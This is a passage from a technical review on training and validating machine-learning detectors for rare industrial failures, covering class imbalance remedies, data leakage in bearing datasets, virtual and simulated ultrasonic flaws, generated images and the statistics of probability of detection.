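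Comparing the Ottawa data with Paderborn's naturally damaged bearings suggests the same conclusion. On the Ottawa data, 36 training recordings from 12 bearings were enough for a score of 93%. On the Paderborn data, the best model reached only 80% with 880 training recordings from just 11 bearings, seven of them faulty. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment because the two test rigs differ in other ways.

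An inspector relying on the 93% average would not know that the model is much weaker on one type of fault. When Vieira and colleagues set the threshold so that the model found 90% of each type of fault, the false-alarm rate was 46% for damage to the cage, the part that keeps the balls apart, compared with between 6% and 10% for three other types.

### What the few failures do in training

A network usually learns by minimising the log loss, which for each record is $-\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the true answer. At the start of training, a model that gives every record a 50% chance of failure has an average loss of 0.693. If it learns only the base rate of failures, and gives every record a 0.02% chance, the average loss falls to 0.0019, a reduction of 99.7%, although the model still can't tell failures from harmless records. Learning to tell them apart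 can reduce the loss by at most another 0.0019.

The most direct remedy is to give failures more weight. Lazanas and Kampouropoulos use a common version of this as their baseline, weighting each class in inverse proportion to its frequency. In the running example, each failure would count as much as 4,999 harmless records, so the two classes would have equal influence.

Such weights distort the probabilities that the deferral rule needs. The model behaves as if half of all records contained a failure, so its score $s$ has to be converted back before anyone compares it with a threshold:

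$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{1}{4999}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}$$

A score of 50% then means a 0.02% chance of failure, which is the base rate. The threshold of about 0.105% from the earlier cost calculation corresponds to a score of 84%. An operator who mistook the raw score for a probability would hand over far too many records.

Focal loss takes another approach and reduces the influence of records that the model already gets right:

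$$-(1-p_t)^{\gamma}\log p_t$$

The exponent $\gamma$ is often 2. Suppose a half-trained model gives the right answer a probability of 99% on every harmless record and 10% on every failure. Under the ordinary loss, the 20 failures make up about 4% of the total. Under focal loss with $\gamma=2$, they make up more than 99%. This stops the harmless records from outweighing the failures, but it also shifts weight to mislabelled records, because the model tends to give their labels a low probability. With so few failures, a handful of mislabelled records can strongly affect training.

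Engineers can also change the data themselves. Random undersampling throws away harmless records until the classes are equal, which here would mean keeping 20 and discarding 99,960, along with most of the examples of what normal variation looks like. Simple oversampling copies the failures. SMOTE, short for synthetic minority oversampling technique, makes new ones by interpolation. It takes a recorded failure $x_i$, picks one of the failures most similar to it, $x_j$, and places a new example somewhere on the straight line between them:

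$$x_{\text{new}}=x_i+u\,(x_j-x_i),\qquad 0\le u\le 1$$

If both are cracks of similar shape, the result may be a believable crack. But if a kind of defect has only one example, SMOTE has to pair that example with something else. A point halfway between a crack and a patch of corrosion may resemble neither, and may even fall among the harmless records.

Like the cost weights described earlier, these methods add no information. Weighting can't account for a kind of failure that nobody has recorded, because that failure contributes nothing to the training loss. Copying only repeats recorded failures, and SMOTE only creates points between them. Lazanas and Kampouropoulos propose training a separate generator of artificial examples for each type of failure, which stops the method from mixing types but still requires recorded examples of every type.

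### Forty failures of a forest rover

*GAFT* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a real robot to show what can go wrong even when the remedies work as intended. The researchers drove a wheeled rover through a forest and recorded a failure only when contact with an obstacle immobilised it and a person had to step in. They collected 40 failures. In 29 the rover hit a long, light-coloured fallen log, and in 11 it hit a short, dark stump of wood. The dataset contained 124 images from the moments before these failures and 2,817 images of normal driving. As is typical, the labels recorded that the rover got stuck soon after an image was taken, but not which object in the image was responsible.

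Xu and colleagues then trained on one kind of failure and tested on the other. They started from DINOv2, a vision model that had learned general features from many unlabelled images, and adapted it in four standard ways. They used focal loss, added 20 altered copies of each failure image and tuned the alarm threshold. They measured performance with F2, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of failures found with the share of alarms that are correct, giving more weight to the share of failures found.

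| Method | F2 on the kind used in training | F2 on the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Four adapted models | 0.83 to 0.95 | 0.004 to 0.028 |
| DINOv2 without adaptation | – | 0.061 |
| Random alarms at the rate of failures in the data | – | 0.042 |

The adapted models did worse on the other kind of failure than both random alarms and the unadapted model. In at least 70% of the test runs, they found none of the failures. The obvious explanation is that they had learned incidental features, such as the pale colour of the logs, instead of what makes an object dangerous to a rover. Xu and colleagues say their results fit this explanation but don't show which features the models used.

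The high scores in the middle column may also be somewhat inflated. The researchers kept altered copies of the same image together during validation, but they do not report doing so for different images from the same approach to an obstacle. If such images ended up on both sides of a split, the model could have recognised the scene. This doesn't affect the important results, which are those on the other kind of failure.

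Information from outside the failure data did help. Xu and colleagues took 15,223 pairs of photographs and depth maps from a different robot, with no hazard labels, and used them to direct the model's attention to nearby objects standing between 5 and 50 centimetres above the ground. F2 on the unseen kind rose to an average of 0.376 over ten training runs, a large improvement, but the model still missed nearly two thirds of the failure images. The method also relies on the engineers guessing correctly what future failures will have in common. Because they chose objects above the ground, it would presumably be of little use for detecting a hole.

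### Simulated and missing data in 3W

Researchers who have no failure data of their own usually turn to public datasets, but these have problems too. The 3W dataset is among the more realistic, because its makers deliberately left faulty sensors and missing values in the real recordings, but only half of its recordings are real. Of the 450 recordings of rapid productivity loss, 439 are simulated, so a detection rate over all 450 mostly measures performance on simulated data.

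The simulations all come from one model of one well. They contain no noise and represent a growing hydrate blockage as a valve that closes at a steady rate. None of them shows purely normal operation, so a classifier that sorts whole recordings could score very well by labelling every noise-free recording a failure. That rule would be useless on a real well. The 20 recordings that experts drew on paper and a program digitised cover only patterns that experts already knew.

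Vargas and colleagues list 65.9% of variables as missing, among the difficulties of real data, but this figure appears to include simulated and drawn recordings, because the total behind it matches the number of all 2,228 recordings. More than half of the gaps are in the simulated and drawn recordings, where the 20 variables added in the current version are empty. The share for real recordings can be at most about 60%, which is still very high.

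The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *3W dataset* (2019) is an older copy with 1,984 recordings and eight variables, while the current version has 2,228 recordings and 27 variables. Two papers that report results "on 3W" may therefore have used quite different data.

### Bearings that appear in both training and test

The most widely used bearing dataset comes from Case Western Reserve University. Its faults are pits, 7 to 28 thousandths of an inch across, that researchers machined into the metal with electric sparks. The dataset has many faulty bearings but only two healthy ones, whereas a factory would see mostly healthy ones. Artificial damage can also be a poor guide to natural damage, as the Paderborn researchers found when models trained on their artificially damaged bearings did badly on the naturally damaged ones.

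A more serious problem is leakage, which occurs when the test data share something with the training data that data in real use won't. Each bearing has its own vibration pattern. If recordings of one bearing are in both sets, a model can recognise the bearing and recall its label without learning anything about faults. Vieira and colleagues showed this by training a model once and changing only the test data. The model scored 100% on Case Western bearings it had already seen, running under a different motor load, but 63% on bearings it had not seen.

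Some of that drop may be due to fault size, because in this dataset a new bearing with the same type of fault has a fault of a different size. The Paderborn results are less affected by this problem. There, a model that worked directly on the vibration signal scored 99% on repeat measurements of familiar bearings, 87% on familiar bearings under a new operating condition, and 54% on new bearings, barely better than guessing.

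The practice is still common. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025 and found that eight had split the data at random and nine by operating condition. Either method can put recordings of the same bearing in both the training and test sets. The remaining paper did not explain its method. Nearly all 18 reported results above 97%. The sample is small and only partly random, but it agrees with earlier reviews that found similar problems in over 90% of papers. Ultrasonic data carries the same risk, because neighbouring records of one crack are as closely related as two recordings of one bearing.

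### Rare failures from a simulator

Some research on rare failures uses only simulated failures. Lazanas and Kampouropoulos tested their method on AI4I 2020, a table of 10,000 rows from a simulated manufacturing process. About 340 rows (3.4%) are failures, a base rate 170 times that of the running example, and the table has no missing values or duplicate rows. *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment* (Benamirouche, Ziou and Fass, 2026) uses 27 simulated refrigerators, 17 to train the model and ten to test how well it adapts to new machines.

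Simulated data are reasonable for comparing methods under controlled conditions, and the refrigerators differ in their sensors and in how they fail. But a simulator only produces the kinds of failure its author thought of. In AI4I, one kind occurs when the difference between air and process temperature is small and the machine turns slowly. Lazanas and Kampouropoulos knew this from the dataset's documentation and gave their classifiers the temperature difference as an extra input, which comes close to encoding the rule. In a real plant, nobody could supply such a rule for a failure that has never happened.

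## What can stand in for failures that have not been recorded?

Engineers with few recorded failures can copy the ones they have, damage parts on purpose, simulate or generate new examples, or use records from other plants. They can also train a detector on normal data alone. In ultrasonic inspection, the copies are called virtual flaws, which are recorded flaw signals that software inserts into data from flaw-free material. Virtual flaws were used to train inspectors before they were used to train neural networks, and the model in the reactor-head trials, covered in a later section, also learned from them.

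### Three cracks and 20,000 images

Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019). They began with a stainless steel pipe weld containing three thermal fatigue cracks, 1.6, 4.0 and 8.6 mm deep. Repeated heating and cooling causes such cracks, and a specialist company had grown these three deliberately. A single pass of the probe recorded 454 echoes, which together form a picture of a slice through the weld.

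The software compares the data over a crack, point by point, with data from a sound area. The difference is the crack's signal $s$, and the software can add it to the data anywhere else along the weld. In its simplest form this amounts to

$$s=z_{\text{crack}}-z_{\text{sound}},\qquad z_{\text{new}}=z'_{\text{sound}}+a\,s$$

where $z$ stands for recorded data, the prime marks a new location, and $a$ is a multiplier. Setting $a$ below 1 weakens the echo so that it represents a smaller crack. The method assumes that a crack's echo simply adds to whatever surrounds it, and that strength is the main difference between the echo of a large crack and that of a small one. Virkkunen and colleagues state the second assumption openly. It is convenient, but a real small crack may also differ in the shape of its echo.

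In this way they made 20,000 images, some with cracks and some without. Inserting a crack can leave faint traces, and if only the cracked images had them, a network could learn to detect the traces instead of the cracks. The researchers therefore also copied patches of undamaged material from one place to another, which put the same traces into images without cracks.

They then gave 200 new images, 86 of them with cracks, to the network and to three experienced inspectors.

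| | Crack size found 90% of the time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector 1 | 3.0 mm | 36 |
| Inspector 2 | 2.7 mm | 917 |
| Inspector 3 | 5.6 mm | 2 |
| Network | 0.9 mm | 0 |

The network found all 86 cracks in the test, so its 0.9 mm figure is just the size of the smallest one. The smallest crack actually in the metal was 1.6 mm deep.

Virkkunen and colleagues overstate this performance by calling it superhuman. The test images were new, but they came from the same three cracks as the training images, so the network only had to recognise familiar cracks at new places and strengths. The inspectors and the network also seem to have had different tasks. Inspectors marked locations and, judging by their 917 false alarms, could raise several in one image, while the network gave one yes-or-no answer per image. In an earlier study with similar data, the best inspector reached 1 mm with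 fewer than 20 false alarms, not far behind the network.

The experiment shows that a network can learn to pick a known crack signal out of the noise of a difficult weld, a task that simple limits on echo strength handle poorly. It provides little evidence about other cracks. Virkkunen and colleagues acknowledge that three flaws cannot capture natural variation and that they do not expect the network, as it stands, to work for general crack detection. The next section covers whether virtual flaws can count as test evidence at all.

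### Saw cuts in place of cracks

Virtual flaws still have to be made from real signals. These often come from mock-ups, which are test pieces built with known flaws. Mock-ups are expensive and tend to suit only one kind of inspection. The cheapest flaw to put into a mock-up is a slot cut with a saw or an electric spark. The slot has smooth walls and an even width, while a fatigue crack is rough and may be partly closed, so the two reflect sound differently.

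In *An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation*, done at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the US nuclear regulator, Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer (2023) tested how well a network trained on one kind of flaw, saw cuts or thermal fatigue cracks, works on the other. Their stainless steel specimens were two flat plates with four saw cuts each, a pipe-to-valve section with three thermal fatigue cracks, and a whole pipe with three such cracks and four saw cuts. The cracks were made in a laboratory, so even this test did not include cracks that grew in service.

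| Flaws used in training | Tested on | Flaw images caught | Sound images wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 saw cuts, first plate | Saw cuts, second plate | 83% | 5% |
| | Cracks, valve section | 31% | 8% |
| | Cracks and saw cuts, whole pipe | 89% | 14% |
| 8 saw cuts, both plates | Cracks, valve section | 95% | 50% |
| | Cracks and saw cuts, whole pipe | 94% | 19% |
| 3 cracks, valve section | Saw cuts, first plate | 88% | 67% |
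| | Saw cuts, second plate | 100% | 99% |
| | Cracks and saw cuts, whole pipe | 0% | 0% |
| 3 cracks, whole pipe | Saw cuts, first plate | 2% | 0% |
| | Saw cuts, second plate | 20% | 0% |
| | Cracks, valve section | 0% | 0% |
| | Saw cuts, same pipe | 92% | 11% |

These figures are per image, and each flaw appears in many images. A model that marks a crack in only some images may still lead an inspector to it, if those marks stand out from the false alarms.

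The network trained on four saw cuts caught 83% to 100% of the images of each crack in the whole pipe, but only 16% to 54% in the valve section. Sun and colleagues suggest that this was because the probe had to inspect the valve section's cracks through the weld and because those cracks were relatively small. The size explanation is hard to accept, because their measurements show that the cracks in the two specimens covered nearly the same range of depths. The crack caught least often, at 16%, went through about two thirds of the wall. The network also marked 8% of sound images, so that large crack barely stood out. The weld seems the better explanation, and it means that saw cuts in easy positions are a poor substitute for cracks that are harder to inspect.

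Training on saw cuts from both plates doubled the data but added little variety. To catch 95% of the crack images in the valve section, the resulting network also had to flag half of the crack-free ones. An inspector who still had to read half of all the data would gain little from the screening.

Networks trained on cracks did even worse. One marked nearly everything on the second plate and nothing on the whole pipe. However, these networks also had fewer flaw images to learn from. The four saw cuts on the first plate provided 406, while the three cracks provided 138 in the valve section and 80 in the whole pipe. The results therefore do not establish that saw cuts make better training material than cracks.

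The last row of the table looks like the leakage in the bearing studies. A network trained on the cracks in the whole pipe caught 92% of the saw-cut images from that same pipe, but at most 20% of the flaw images from any other specimen, probably because it had learned something about the pipe itself. Sun and colleagues recommend keeping each specimen entirely in training or entirely in testing, and this is the right precaution for virtual flaws too.

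More varied training data helped. A network trained on the valve cracks and then retrained on the four saw cuts from the whole pipe separated flaws from sound material on the two plates better than a network trained on either set alone.

*Classification of Ultrasonic B-Scan Images from Welding Defects* (Sun, Jacob and Ramuhalli, 2024), a conference paper with overlapping authors, appears to summarise the same experiments. It reports that training on saw cuts generalised well to fatigue cracks. The table supports that for one of the two specimens with cracks.

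Later work by some of the same researchers is more encouraging. In *Assessment of classification results of welding defects on UT testing signals*, Miorelli, Bannouf and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 500 labelled samples from one weld specimen and tested them on three others. The models used a small set of features that describe how the echo changes as the probe moves, rather than whole images. They report that the models generalised well. This is plausible because features chosen for physical reasons should be less tied to one specimen than those a network learns from a few hundred images. But the study used only four specimens, and the approach may not work with a different inspection procedure.

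### Simulated echoes

A simulation calculates the ultrasonic echo from a description of the part, the probe and the flaw. An engineer can easily change the flaw's size, angle and position, including to combinations that no mock-up contains. The accuracy of the result depends on how well the description matches the real metal. *Ultrasonic Modeling and Simulation for Nuclear Nondestructive Evaluation* (Jacob and Diaz, 2023), guidance written for the US nuclear regulator, sets out ways to check a model before anyone relies on its results.

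The background is often harder to simulate than the flaw. McKnight, Pierce and colleagues studied this in composite parts in *A comparison of methods for generating synthetic training data for domain adaption* (2023). The preprint, *GANs and alternative methods of synthetic noise generation for domain adaption* (2023), reports results as F1, which is like the F2 score used for the forest rover but gives equal weight to the share of flaws found and the share of alarms that are correct. The researchers trained all the networks on some form of simulated data and tested them on real scans.

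| Training data | F1 on real scans |
|---|---|
| Simulation alone | 0.394 |
| Simulated images altered by a generative network to resemble real scans | 0.843 |
| Simulated flaws placed in real flaw-free scans | 0.688 |
| Simulated flaws with noise added to the image | 0.629 |
| Simulated flaws with noise added to the signal | 0.738 |

Every row started from simulated flaws, so most of the gain must come from more realistic noise. Oddly, real backgrounds did worse than noise simulated at the level of the signal. This may be because a clean simulated flaw looks out of place in a real scan, and the network learns to detect the mismatch. Virkkunen and colleagues guarded against this problem by copying flaw-free patches.

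Adding a few real flaws to simulated training data can make a network more accurate. Pyle (2022), in *Domain adapted deep learning*, used a network to measure the length of 15 notches, between 1 and 5 mm long, from ultrasonic images. A network trained only on simulated data was typically wrong by 0.64 mm, and one trained only on real notches by 1.5 mm. Combining the simulations with three real notches reduced the error to 0.5 mm. The method trains the network to ignore features that reveal whether an image is simulated or real, so that it relies on those common to both. This is good evidence that simulation helps when there are almost no real examples. However, the test only measured notches already known to be there, so it does not show how many unknown cracks the network would miss in a noisy weld.

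Recent research still mixes simulated and experimental data. *Machine Learning-Based Ultrasonic Weld Characterization Using Hierarchical Wave Modeling* (2025) describes training first on approximate simulations that need little computation, then on detailed simulations or real welds. *A Multi-Fidelity Convolutional Autoencoder-Transfer Learning Framework for Guided-Wave-Based Damage Diagnosis* (2026) combines a large simulated dataset with a small experimental one. Sheehan, Miorelli and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of a Deep Learning Methodology for Automatic Detection and Characterization*, used simulated images for both training and validation. Validating on simulated images can reveal that a network has failed to learn from the simulator, but not that the simulator models the weld incorrectly.

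### Generated images

A generative model learns from recorded examples what flaws look like and then produces new examples. The ultrasonic studies here most often use a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which trains two networks against each other. One produces images, and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. As the second network improves, the first has to produce more convincing images.

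In *Generative adversarial network with object detector discriminator for enhanced defect detection*, Posilović, Medak and colleagues (2021) compared several kinds of artificial image on the same task, which makes their test unusually informative. They scanned six steel blocks containing 68 artificial defects and split the images so that no defect appeared in both the training and test sets. They then trained the same type of detector on different mixtures of data.

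In one study, researchers trained a GAN to take a black image with white boxes and fill each box with a defect. As an added check during training, a detector already trained on real images was run on each generated image and its real counterpart, and the GAN had to make the detector's results on the two images match. For comparison, the researchers cut out recorded defects and pasted them onto defect-free images in places of similar brightness.

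The score below is average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more defects in the right place and raises fewer false alarms. A perfect detector scores 100%.

| Training images | Artificial only | Artificial and real |
|---|---|---|
| Real only, for comparison | – | 71.0% |
| Cut and pasted | 47.4% | 69.9% |
| GAN without the detector check | 62.2% | 69.3% |
| GAN with the detector check | 72.1% | 75.7% |

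Only the last method gave better results than the 2,278 real training images, even though each method produced 200,000 artificial ones. Posilović and colleagues say that the pasted images looked realistic to people and suggest that small errors in the pasting taught the detector the wrong features. An engineer therefore can't judge artificial data by eye, but can train a detector with and without it and compare the results on real flaws that weren't used to make it.

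The 47.4% is not directly comparable with Virkkunen and colleagues' perfect score, although both methods copy recorded flaws. Posilović and colleagues pasted pieces of finished images, without copying flaw-free patches as a control, and they tested on defects that the detector had not been trained on. The use of new defects may matter more than the difference in copying method. Comparing both methods on unfamiliar cracks would be far more useful than either result alone.

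The improvement from 71.0% to 75.7% is worthwhile but modest for 88 times as many images. The paper gives only one result for each mixture, so we can't tell how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. The GAN also learned from the same defects as the detector. It could show them in new places, against new backgrounds and in new combinations, but it had no other information about what defects look like.

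Industry is still interested in synthetic data. In *Generating Synthetic Ut Data With Deep Learning*, EPRI describes a project that uses its large collection of ultrasonic recordings to generate data that would supplement or even replace flaw simulation. *SynSur* (2026) generates synthetic data for defects on industrial surfaces. Replacing simulation entirely would give up its main advantage, which is that engineers can specify flaws nobody has recorded.

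### Records from other plants

Pooling is the only way to add real failures without waiting for them. Its benefit depends on how common each kind of failure is. If a kind accounts for a share $q$ of all failures, the chance that a collection of $n$ independent failures contains none of that kind is

$$(1-q)^n$$

Suppose five plants with the same mix of failures have recorded 20 each.

| Share of all failures | Chance that one plant has no example | Chance that five plants have none |
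|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 61% |

Pooling would almost certainly provide at least one example of the more common kind of failure, but probably none of the rarer kind. The plants would need about 600 failures between them to have a 95% chance of recording the rarer kind at least once.

There are also practical obstacles. Posilović and colleagues mention legal restrictions on data from real inspections. Virkkunen and colleagues point out that flawed parts from nuclear plants may be radioactive, which makes them hard to scan again under controlled conditions.

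Even when plants share their recordings, differences in how they made them can cancel the benefit. Sun and colleagues showed this effect by preparing the test images differently from the training images. Technicians had recorded the specimens at different amplifications, which the researchers normally corrected. When they skipped this correction, the share of flaw images caught on the second plate fell from 83% to 28%. When they corrected the amplification but did not crop out irrelevant echoes, the share fell to zero. Skipping the amplification correction did no harm on the whole pipe, so an engineer who checked only that specimen would have missed the problem.

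A plant that joins a pool therefore has to share its settings along with its recordings. Labels need the same care, because in the same study a small error in the recorded starting point of a scan caused images at the edges of flaws to be mislabelled. Preliminary tests suggested that mislabelling could lower accuracy by 20 percentage points or more.

### Detectors that learn only what is normal

A normal-only detector learns from the plentiful harmless records and flags any record that differs from them. This suits a system with an expert behind it, since the detector only has to find records worth reviewing and doesn't have to identify the type of failure.

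Many methods for images work on small patches. PatchCore, a well-known example, uses a network that has already learned general features from ordinary photographs. The network turns each patch of each normal image into a list of numbers, and the method stores a representative selection of these lists. For a new image $x$, it finds the stored patch most similar to each new one, and the patch with the poorest match sets the score:

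$$A(x)=\max_{p\in x}\;\min_{m\in M}\;\lVert\phi(p)-\phi(m)\rVert$$

Here $M$ is the stored collection and $\phi(p)$ is the list of numbers for patch $p$. A scratch on one corner of a part can raise the score even if the rest of the part is perfect, and the method needs no example of a scratch.

The method needs the stored images to be truly normal. If one of them contains an overlooked crack, a patch from that crack may enter the collection, and every later crack like it will closely match that patch and get a low score. A single patch is enough because the score depends on the nearest match. Weighting or averaging would not cause this problem. Inspection archives are vulnerable to it because nobody re-examines the cleared records.

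The other assumption is that failures look more unusual than harmless variation. That is reasonable on a production line with fixed lighting and identical parts. In a weld, however, the grain of the metal and the shape of the joint also produce irregular echoes, and a crack's echo may stand out less than theirs. General features learned from photographs may not help much with such data. Without adaptation, the general-purpose model DINOv2 did little better than random alarms even on the forest rover's ordinary photographs.

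For machines with sensors, engineers more often predict what each sensor should read and look for readings that differ. General-purpose forecasting models, trained on many kinds of time series, could make these predictions without any training on the machine. But if a failure develops slowly, a forecast based on recent readings can shift along with it, so the failure doesn't stand out. Predicting the readings from the machine's operating conditions avoids this.

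Maione, Lino and colleagues (2026), in *On Using Machine Learning to Early Detect Catastrophic Failures*, took that approach with a sixteen-cylinder marine diesel engine. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict healthy sensor readings from the engine's speed and power. They had 37,109 healthy readings and generated as many again. With $y$ for a measured reading and $\hat y$ for its prediction, the relative deviation is

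$$e(t)=\frac{y(t)-\hat y(t)}{\hat y(t)}$$

An ordinary alarm goes off when a reading departs from its expected value by about 5% to 10%. Maione and colleagues instead watched how fast $e$ was changing and how fast that rate was changing. They set the limits at the largest values from a healthy run.

The method was tested on one failure, a bearing collapse that destroyed the engine during a trial. Its alarms came earlier than those from the ordinary 5% limit and from a one-class support vector machine, a standard method that draws a boundary around healthy data. The support vector machine did not consistently output "faulty" until about 20,000 seconds into the recording.

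This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers chose which variables to watch by checking which deviated most during that same bearing collapse. An engineer with no recorded failure could not do this and would have to watch many more of the engine's roughly 90 sensors, with more chances of a false alarm.

The limits are also too tight. If two healthy runs differ only by chance, either is equally likely to have the higher maximum, so the second run has a 50% chance of exceeding a limit set at the first run's maximum. That is the chance for one signal, but Maione and colleagues' procedure monitors two rates of change for each of several variables and switches the engine off when any of them exceeds its limit. On a ship, it would be better to send such alarms to an engineer and to set the limits from many healthy runs.

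The rates of change for the water pump's pressure were above their limits throughout the failed run. The bearing may already have been failing more than five hours before the standard method detected it, or that run may have differed from the healthy one in some harmless way. Here too, one failed run of one engine is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Kinds that nobody thought to model

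Multiplying examples can make a collection look more complete than it is. In the previous section, Turing and Good's estimate for 20 failures of 15 kinds put the chance that the next failure is of a new kind at between 50% and 70%. If an engineer turns each failure into 1,000 virtual flaws, the collection grows to 20,000 examples and no kind appears only once. The same formula then gives a chance of zero. The real chance has not changed, but the formula is valid only for independent failures, and the engineer still has only 20 of those.

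The 1,000 copies of each failure can still teach a model to recognise it deeper in the metal, against a noisier background or with a weaker echo. This matters a great deal when the model has been trained on only one recording of a crack. Simulations and mock-ups can also include a kind of failure that has never occurred, as long as somebody thinks of it. For a kind that nobody has thought of, an operator depends on another plant having recorded it or on a detector trained only on normal data flagging it as unusual.

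Engineers can get some idea of how a model would perform on an unrecorded kind of failure by leaving one known kind out of everything, including the simulations and the virtual flaws, and then testing on it, much as Xu and colleagues did with the logs and stumps. The result is likely to be optimistic, because the known kinds are all ones that existing inspections could find.

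## How many failures does it take to show that a detector works?

A detector that finds every failure in a test may still miss some in use, and how many it might miss depends on the number of failures in the test. A detector with a true detection rate of $P$ finds all of $n$ independent failures with probability $P^n$. If $P$ is 90%, the probability of finding all the failures in a test of 29 is $0.9^{29}$, or 4.7%, and it is lower for a worse detector. A perfect score on 29 failures therefore shows a detection rate of at least 90%, with 95% confidence.

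The same reasoning works for any rate. A perfect score shows a detection rate of at least $P$ when

$$P^n\le 0.05\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln P}\approx\frac{3}{1-P}$$

So the engineer needs about three failures divided by the miss rate to be ruled out. If the detector misses one failure, the condition becomes harder to meet, because a detector with rate $P$ has more ways to do that well by luck:

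$$P^n+n(1-P)P^{n-1}\le 0.05$$

| Detection rate to show | Failures needed with no miss | Failures needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Allowing one miss raises the number of failures needed by almost 60%, from 29 to 46. The engineer has to decide before the test how many misses to allow. An engineer who plans for 29 failures, sees one miss and then adds 17 more failures gives the detector a second chance to pass. A detector that finds only 90% of failures would then pass about 7% of the time instead of 5%.

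In the running example of 100,000 inspection records, the model handed over 19 of the 20 failures. That shows a detection rate of at least 78%, so the true miss rate could be as high as 22%, although the measured rate was 5%. Handing over all 20 would still have shown only that the detection rate was at least 86%.

Good detectors can also easily fail these tests. To have a 90% chance of catching all 299 failures, a detector needs a true miss rate of about 0.035%, nearly 30 times lower than the 1% the test is meant to rule out.

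### Probability of detection

A single detection rate depends on which failures the engineer puts in the test, since large flaws are usually easier to find than small ones. Inspectors therefore estimate the probability of detection (POD), the chance that an inspection finds a flaw of a given size. The raw material is hit/miss data, a list of flaw sizes with a 1 for each flaw found and a 0 for each one missed. Analysts usually fit an S-shaped logistic curve to it:

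$$\mathrm{POD}(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_1+\beta_2 a)}}$$

Here $a$ is the flaw's depth, and engineers choose $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ to make the observed hits and misses as likely as possible. With $\beta_1=-2.2$ and $\beta_2=1.1$ per millimetre, for example, the inspection finds half of all flaws 2 mm deep and 90% of those 4 mm deep. The depth at which it finds 90% of flaws, here 4 mm, is called $a_{90}$. Because the curve is only an estimate, engineers also draw a lower 95% confidence bound beneath it. This bound reaches 90% at a greater depth, called $a_{90/95}$, and they can say with 95% confidence that the inspection finds at least 90% of flaws that deep.

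A US military handbook recommends at least 60 different flaws for such a curve and notes that 120 give a much more precise result. This takes far fewer flaws than testing 29 at every size of interest, but only because it assumes the shape of the curve. *Guidance for Performing Probability of Detection Analysis for Nuclear Power Component Inspections* (Meyer and Holmes, 2022) gives data from an international trial that readers can use to check this assumption. Teams working from the outside looked for cracks running around the circumference of small pipe welds.

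| Crack depth, share of wall | Found | Rate | 95% confidence range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 16 of 36 | 44% | 28–62% |
| 10–20% | 15 of 24 | 63% | 41–81% |
| 20–30% | 31 of 34 | 91% | 76–98% |
| 30–40% | 14 of 16 | 88% | 62–98% |
| 40–50% | 14 of 16 | 88% | 62–98% |
| 50–60% | 7 of 8 | 88% | 47–100% |
| 60–70% | 22 of 25 | 88% | 69–97% |
| 70–80% | 8 of 8 | 100% | 69–100% |

The detection rate climbs as expected, then seems to level off at about 88% for cracks between 30% and 70% of the wall. A logistic curve can't level off there, because it keeps rising towards 100%. If the plateau is real, about one in eight inspections of a deep crack misses it, and a fitted logistic curve would partly hide this. There are too few data to be sure, since one awkward crack or one weak team could account for the eight misses in that range.

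Depth may be the wrong measure for some flaws. In the Oak Ridge experiments described earlier, the crack that the network caught least often extended through about two thirds of the wall. A curve based on depth would have predicted that it was among the easiest to detect.

More data do not necessarily resolve the uncertainty. The American industry's qualification tests included 1,675 attempts to detect comparable cracks, roughly ten times as many as the international trials, so their confidence bounds were much tighter. But the resulting curve was flatter, with higher detection of small cracks and lower detection of large ones. Meyer and Holmes list several possible reasons, including different crack sizes and the fact that qualification data contain far more hits than misses. The bounds cover only the uncertainty within one study, and the difference between the studies is larger than that.

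A perfect score causes a different problem. If the detector finds every flaw in the test, the standard method cannot fit a curve because the data don't show where detection starts to fall off. Some analysts add invented data points, such as misses at zero depth. These can change the answer, so Meyer and Holmes ask analysts to report them and show how much difference they make. An engineer with a perfect score could instead use the zero-miss rule and state which flaw sizes the test included. For 8 hits out of 8, that rule gives a detection rate of at least 69%, matching the last row of the table.

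Those eight hits are separate observations, though, not necessarily separate cracks. Ten teams each examining the same ten cracks counts as 100 observations. The nuclear trials had only about 10 to 25 different circumferential cracks, so all eight hits may have been on the same one.

### 300 copies of three cracks

Virtual flaws, being copies of recorded ones, raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Suppose a test has 300 virtual flaws, 100 from each of three real cracks. If the detector finds one copy of a crack, it will probably find the others too. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the results on two copies of the same crack. It is 0 if the results are unrelated, and 1 if the detector always finds either all the copies or none. With $m$ copies of each crack, $n$ virtual flaws are worth about

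$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Statisticians call the denominator the design effect. With a correlation of 0.5 it is $1+99\times0.5=50.5$, so the 300 virtual flaws are worth about six. A perfect score on 300 independent flaws would show a detection rate of 99%. On six, it shows about 60%.

Three cracks at this correlation never provide more evidence than six independent flaws, however many copies the engineer makes of each crack. With 100 copies of each, the engineer would need 15 real cracks to show a rate of 90% and 151 to show 99%.

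The formula is for the uncertainty of an average, so using it with the zero-miss rule is an approximation. More seriously, the engineer can't estimate $\rho$ from a perfect score, because a correlation can only be estimated when results vary. The cautious choice is to assume that $\rho$ is 1 and count only the real cracks. Detecting all three of them shows a detection rate of at least 37%.

In Virkkunen and colleagues' 2019 study, a network found all 86 test cracks. Those 86 came from three real cracks, so at a correlation of 0.5 they too provide about as much evidence as six independent cracks. The test is also weaker because the network had trained on the same three real cracks.

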